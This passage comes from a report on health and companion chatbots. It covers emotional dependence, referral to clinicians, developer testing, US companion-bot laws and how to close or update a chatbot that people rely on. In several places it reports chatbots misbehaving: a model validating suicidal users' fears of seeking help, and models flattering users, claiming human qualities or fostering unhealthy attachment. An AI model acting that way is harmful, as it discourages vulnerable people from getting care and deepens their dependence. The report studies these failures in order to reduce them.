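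The same paper proposes that regulators cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, on the grounds that memory speeds up attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives that claim little support, since memory had much smaller effects than a relationship-seeking manner. A cap would also remove a chatbot's record that a user was suicidal the week before.

### Referral to a clinician

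Referral matters most when a person's reliance on a chatbot hides a problem that needs treatment, such as health anxiety or depression. The chatbot has to recognise the problem, recommend the right kind of help and, ideally, make the next step easy. Checking whether the person got that help is a separate task, as it is in crisis care.

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm with simulated users. The model responded appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% of cases without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and in 94% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. Both figures have wide margins of error. A company that builds a health chatbot on the model has to write its own system prompt, so it can't assume its chatbot will reach the higher figure.

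The model also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, even as it directed them to human support. Such sympathy could discourage people from seeking that support. Anthropic changed the instructions on its website, which partly solved the problem. Those instructions also steer people away from an eating disorders helpline that has closed, which shows that someone needs to keep helpline numbers up to date.

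If a chatbot refers people every time they mention sadness, they will learn not to mention it. Where the waiting list is four months long, a referral also doesn't replace the chatbot's support during the wait.

### Watching for signs of dependence

A health chatbot could ask users every month whether they have cancelled plans in order to use it, whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and how they would manage if it were unavailable for a week. The software can combine the answers with changes in how often they use it and repeat a question.

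Existing questionnaires may not be good enough to detect dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that current measures of AI dependence didn't match participants' own reports of being dependent. Either the measures or the participants could be wrong, since people can be slow to notice a habit.

Dependence is also difficult to detect from conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes people who turned to companions more and more for emotional support, often while expressing sadness. One repeatedly asked a character called "Psychologist" for help with stress. But patients are supposed to ask a mental health chatbot for this kind of help repeatedly.

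Rarity makes matters worse. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users:

1. 150 people show heightened attachment, and the detector flags 135 of them.
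2. 99,850 people don't, and it flags about 1,000 of them.
3. Only 135 of roughly 1,135 flags are correct, or 12%.

If 5% of a health chatbot's users were affected, 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In either case, a flag should lead to a tactful question, not a locked account. The software also shouldn't store "emotionally dependent" as a fact about someone because of a single flag.

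### How developers test before and after release

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an early test of whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The share of replies that followed them rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of the default model to 97.6% for the October version.

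Such a high score left little room to measure further progress, and the company now also tests with conversations that develop turn by turn. Another model plays a user who tries to draw the chatbot into breaking the rules, and a grader checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports compliance on emotional reliance of 85.7% for GPT-5.1, 98.5% for GPT-5.4, 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model can score lower than an older one, so a health chatbot's developer should repeat the tests before switching models.

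These percentages are for single replies. If each reply had a 95.3% chance of complying, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 0.953²⁰ or 38% chance of having no failures. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But even a small failure rate per reply can add up over months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna didn't differ significantly from their predecessors.

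Independent benchmarks look at companion-like behaviour more broadly. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies into three kinds:

- Companionship-reinforcing replies affirm, return or deepen the user's emotional framing, for example by flattering the user or claiming human qualities.
- Boundary-maintaining replies restate that the chatbot is artificial, decline an unsuitable emotional role or encourage support from people.
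- Neutral replies do neither.

In one evaluation of four models, now old, all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. *CompanionBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and English, tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Models made for role-play ranked near the bottom of this benchmark, even though they were the most immersive. A developer who chose the model that felt most caring could therefore end up with one of the least supportive.

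Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations to predict how it would behave with real users. The company expected the share of replies that broke its mental health rules to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. After release, developers can sample live conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies about mental health by 65% in live use.

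All these methods assess what the chatbot writes, and none involves tracking a person for three months to see whether they still go to their walking group. A chatbot could follow every rule and still have users who can't manage without it, and the only way to find out would be to ask them repeatedly over time.

### What the law requires

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that 12 American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, protect minors and handle crises, and forbid chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed professionals.

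New York has since added a much stricter law for minors, which the governor signed on 28 October. The table covers it and the two earlier laws.

| Law | Which chatbots it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Those that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions | Disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
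| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Those designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and discussing personal matters | State at the start, and every three hours, that it is not human; have a protocol for suicidal users |
| New York S. 9051-B, in force from 1 January 2027 | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language | Keep 12 "unsafe" features from minors; check users' ages before offering them to adults |

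None of the three laws exempts health chatbots as a category. A service like CareCall, which remembers people's ailments and asks how they feel, would probably fall under both earlier laws if it operated in those states. A program that only reminds people to take tablets probably wouldn't.

The new law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes much further. It prohibits operators from giving minors a chatbot that suggests it has human emotions, implies a personal or professional relationship, flatters them or asks unprompted questions about their feelings. It also prohibits using information about a minor's health that the chatbot got from them more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. It exempts customer service, tools limited to efficiency, research or technical assistance, and businesses' internal systems.

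Read literally, this ban rules out most of what a long-term health chatbot does for a 16-year-old. If she mentioned suicidal thoughts or an allergy on Monday, the chatbot couldn't use that information on Wednesday. The ban covers only information acquired "from the user", so a clinic could arguably supply the allergy from her records. Scripted chatbots seem to fall outside the law because they don't use generative AI. The attorney general can issue detailed rules, and it would help if these covered allergies and suicide risk.

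The law also affects adults. An operator must check their age, and can't just take their word for it, before offering them these features, including memory of their health. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies must offer several ways to check age, at least one of which doesn't depend on government identification. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

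California also passed new laws in September. They require developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The laws also limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

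### Medical regulators and psychologists

Whether medical-device rules apply to a product depends mainly on what it is for. In the United States, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is generally not a medical device, while software intended to treat depression generally is. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, including what evidence to require before release and what to monitor afterwards. The agency had not yet authorised any such device. Britain's medicines regulator issued guidance in 2025 to help companies work out whether a mental health product is a medical device, likewise based on its purpose and functions. The guidance doesn't define an acceptable level of emotional dependence.

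In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to rely on generative AI chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, and called for measures to prevent unhealthy dependence on them. The advisory is expert advice and doesn't establish which measures work.

### The objection that limits are paternalistic

Adults can spend their evenings watching television or drinking wine without being sent a reminder every three hours, so it can seem odd to protect them from a polite chatbot. This objection to safeguards is strongest for isolated people. If Bang Chun-ja's talking doll were made less affectionate, no neighbour would come to keep her company instead. The evidence of harm is also modest, since the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues didn't worsen emotional health on average.

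One reply is that many safeguards don't restrict anyone. If a chatbot stops claiming to be lonely, its user is as free as before, and probably freer, because she no longer has to look after its feelings. Fading support is meant to give people more control over their lives. The objection is stronger against daily caps, compulsory reminders and bans on memory, which take away something an adult may have good reasons to want.

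A service should arrange other company for isolated adults before it limits their time with the chatbot, and accept that some will still prefer the chatbot. Adults could also set their own limits in advance, for instance by asking the chatbot to discourage repeated questions about their heart after 10 pm. Stricter rules are easier to justify for children, but a rule that makes a chatbot forget a child's suicidal thoughts guards against dependence when suicide is the greater danger.

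## Changing or closing a chatbot that people rely on

Even someone who isn't dependent on a health chatbot can be worse off when it changes or closes. Suppose the company that runs the heart failure service shuts down in week 3. The woman loses her weight alert and the record of why she missed her tablets, and it may be days before anyone notices that she is gaining weight.

A company that closes a one-off symptom checker owes its past users little, because they already have their answers. A long-term chatbot encourages people to keep relying on it, and they may stop keeping a paper diary or phoning a nurse. Because the company encouraged that reliance, it seems fair to expect it to help them replace what they gave up if the chatbot closes. The same applies if an update changes the chatbot's manner or a fault erases its memory. A price rise can also end the relationship for a pensioner who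 can't afford the new subscription, even though the chatbot is still running.

### When a companion's personality changes

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors from sexual content. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning, and companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". In March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

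*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. After the update, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that software classed as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The negative share didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

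The team's later article in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 54,861 posts and adds ChatGPT's model change in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The 13% starting figure for Replika is only about half the one in the earlier paper, so the size of the increase seems to depend on how the researchers selected or classified posts. Contented users also have little reason to post, so the posts may overrepresent unhappy users.

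The earlier paper includes experiments that avoid some of these problems. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | Can't go back | Can restore the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The companion becomes cold and rejects them | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |

Offering people the option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion by 0.44 standard deviations, but mourning scores stayed well above those for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the offer slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

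Even improvements can upset people. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 13.9 when nothing changed and 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). Mourning averaged 40.0 when the companion's new abilities let it love hundreds of other users at once. All these reactions were to imagined events, and people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

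Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 Reddit posts on real endings of relationships with chatbots. People who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair their companion, sometimes while recognising it was hopeless. Those who had ended the relationship themselves more often seemed at peace with it, though they may already have been readier to let go.

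This seems to conflict with the experiment in which people mourned less when they could return to the old version, but both findings can be true if uncertainty keeps people trying. A company that offers the old version for a while should therefore announce the date of its permanent removal.

### How far this applies to health chatbots

Replika's users are an extreme group, and few people will feel as attached to a blood pressure coach. In two surveys by De Freitas and colleagues, 37% and 49% of Replika users described it as their partner. They expected to mourn it more than their car or favourite app, but less than a pet.

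People tell therapy chatbots about painful subjects. Woebot's founder, Darcy, has presented her survey of its users as evidence that some chatbots create a "human-level bond". If she is right, some users probably grieved when Woebot closed, but no known study followed them.

When a health chatbot closes, the practical losses probably matter more than the emotional ones in most cases. Anyone who uses research on companion apps to predict the effects may therefore overestimate the grief and underestimate the danger of a missed alert or a forgotten drug reaction.

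Some people may even benefit from a break. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others, partly because they asked other people for help. But 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, and they could all go back to it afterwards. The findings may not apply to patients who lose a chatbot they rely on, who may have nobody else to ask in the middle of the night.

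### The closure of Woebot

Woebot Health told users by email in April 2025 that it would retire its app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). They could download their conversations until that day, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July. (Anonymised conversations can still contain details that identify someone.)

STAT (2025) reports that Darcy closed the app because it was difficult to meet the Food and Drug Administration's requirements, which was a problem even before the company began adding generative AI. The decision had little to do with whether people still needed the app. A team of nine stayed on to build something else, whereas a bankrupt company might have had nobody left to answer users' emails.

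About two months' notice and a copy of the conversations are a reasonable minimum. But a transcript is a poor way to hand over care to a new therapist, since few will read three years of daily chats. Woebot Health had told users that it asked about symptoms partly to help them reflect on their progress, so giving them a short summary of their answers would have been a natural last use of the data.

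A closing notice can also direct people to other help. Sutter Health's *Important Notice* for its Scout app is only a few lines long, but it gives the last day of access and has links for requesting data and finding other support.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, from ChatGPT twice.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6–7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users |
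| Within 24 hours | Reversed course after protests, bringing GPT-4o back for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days |
| 13 February 2026 | Withdrew it from ChatGPT but kept it available to software developers |
| 11 March 2026 | Withdrew GPT-5.1 as well |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user who had named the chatbot Hugh wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

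Many users were also angry that nobody had given them a choice. In 52% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", the writer also raised users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of losing a choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how common the feeling was.

In January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could still be several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size. The company offered them newer models with a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth, and said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 was retired less than a month after GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched to it had to adjust again.

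Fortune (2026) reports that some people tried to recreate GPT-4o through the developer service. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an easier option for organisations, which can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. A clinic that builds on somebody else's model should make sure it has such a period before it promises patients continuity.

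### How therapists and trial teams end care

Therapists usually plan the end of therapy with the patient. They agree on a last session, go over what has changed and discuss what the patient will do if the problem returns. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to offer counselling about the ending before treatment stops and to suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the patient or insurer makes this impossible. Psychologists are also expected to plan for interruptions such as their own illness.

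The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical rules for medical research, requires researchers to arrange before a trial how participants will keep getting a treatment that has worked if they still need it afterwards. Participants should learn about these arrangements before they agree to take part. This would be a good model for chatbots, whose users rarely learn when they sign up what will happen if the service closes.

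By these standards, Woebot Health did fairly well on notice. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o without warning, like a therapist sending a colleague to the next session without telling the patient. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a therapist may have 30 patients, while a company may have a million users and can't phone them all, so it has to decide who most needs a call.

### A plan for closing a health chatbot

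No known trial has compared ways of closing a health chatbot. The periods below are suggestions.

| Step | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Gives 90 days' notice by email and text as well as in the app, with a definite last day | Clinical practice; forum posts suggest that uncertainty prolongs distress |
| Review of progress | Offers a final session on what has improved and what to do after a setback | Clinical practice; Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a version but haven't tested it |
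| Exportable summary | Provides one page for the user to check, plus the full record | Inferred from clinical handovers |
| Named alternative | Finds a service that has agreed to take new users | Clinical practice |
| Extra checks | Has a person contact those at risk before and after the last day | Inferred from clinical practice |

Ninety days is longer than either company gave, but it could still be too short where the waiting list for therapy is four months. The company should stop selling annual subscriptions before it announces the closure, and refund any unused months.

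The review has to suit how the person is doing. For the woman who was afraid of buses, the chatbot could go over the journeys she now makes alone and what she does when the fear returns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest presenting the ending as a celebration of growth, but that would be tactless if the person has got worse.

The chatbot can also offer a goodbye, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though their results don't show that it helps. A health chatbot should keep the goodbye friendly and brief, and shouldn't claim to be sad.

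The summary should let a nurse or another chatbot take over without starting from scratch. For the woman with heart failure, it might contain:

- her diuretic, which she takes in the early afternoon because the nurse moved it to suit her bus journeys
- her instruction to phone the nurse if she gains more than 2 kg in three days, which comes from her discharge plan
- her five missed doses in the first two weeks, with the reason
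- her goal of walking to her daughter's house, and the fact that she has got halfway.

She should correct any mistakes before anyone else receives it. Somebody has to take over the weight alert, so a link to a general list of helplines doesn't give her the named alternative she needs. The old service should keep the alert running until her nurse confirms that the new arrangement works.

Users at risk when a chatbot closes include anyone who has recently mentioned suicide, depends on its alerts or has little other company. The company could ask every user how they would manage without the chatbot, and have staff phone those who are worried or don't reply. Staff could call again two weeks after the closure to check whether they had reached the new service. A failing company may not have the money for this, so a clinic or city that pays for a chatbot should use the contract to require the company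 to set the funds aside.

Sometimes a company has no time for any of this. Italy, for example, ordered Replika to stop processing data immediately. A company should therefore keep the summaries and list of alternatives up to date from the start, and agree with a clinic on who will contact the people at highest risk.

### Testing an update before release

Before changing the model, developers can run a regression test, which checks whether something that worked before still works. They give the old and new versions the same stored notes and scripted messages, then compare the replies.

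In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 emotional conversations five times each on three OpenAI models. Another model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 9.07 | 9.20 |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice about panic attacks | 9.68 | 7.64 |

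The overall and empathy scores didn't differ significantly among the three models. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed both the improvement in recognising crises and the worse advice about panic attacks. Setting a minimum score for each scenario is safer.

Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users were wrong to think the newer models had lost their empathy. They tested a small model outside ChatGPT, and an automatic judge that gives nearly everything a 9 for empathy may not detect the loss that users reported. Developers should also have regular users compare old and new replies without knowing which is which.

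Developers need to test the chatbot's memory separately. For the man with the bad knee, the new version should still avoid recommending ibuprofen, identify the left knee as the painful one and leave his wife's hip out of his history. If the developers also change the embedding model, they have to recompute the embeddings for every stored note, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Otherwise the software might no longer find the right notes, even though they are still stored.

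Five runs are too few to reliably catch a dangerous mistake. If the new version forgets the ulcer in 5% of replies, the chance that the mistake appears in none of five independent runs is 0.95⁵, or 77%. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The developers can then release the update to a small, randomly chosen group and compare missed check-ins, complaints and distress with everyone else's. They should tell users about the change beforehand and, unless the old version is unsafe, let them keep that version until a stated date. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that this would ease the loss for some people, but that it would be better to avoid making the chatbot colder.
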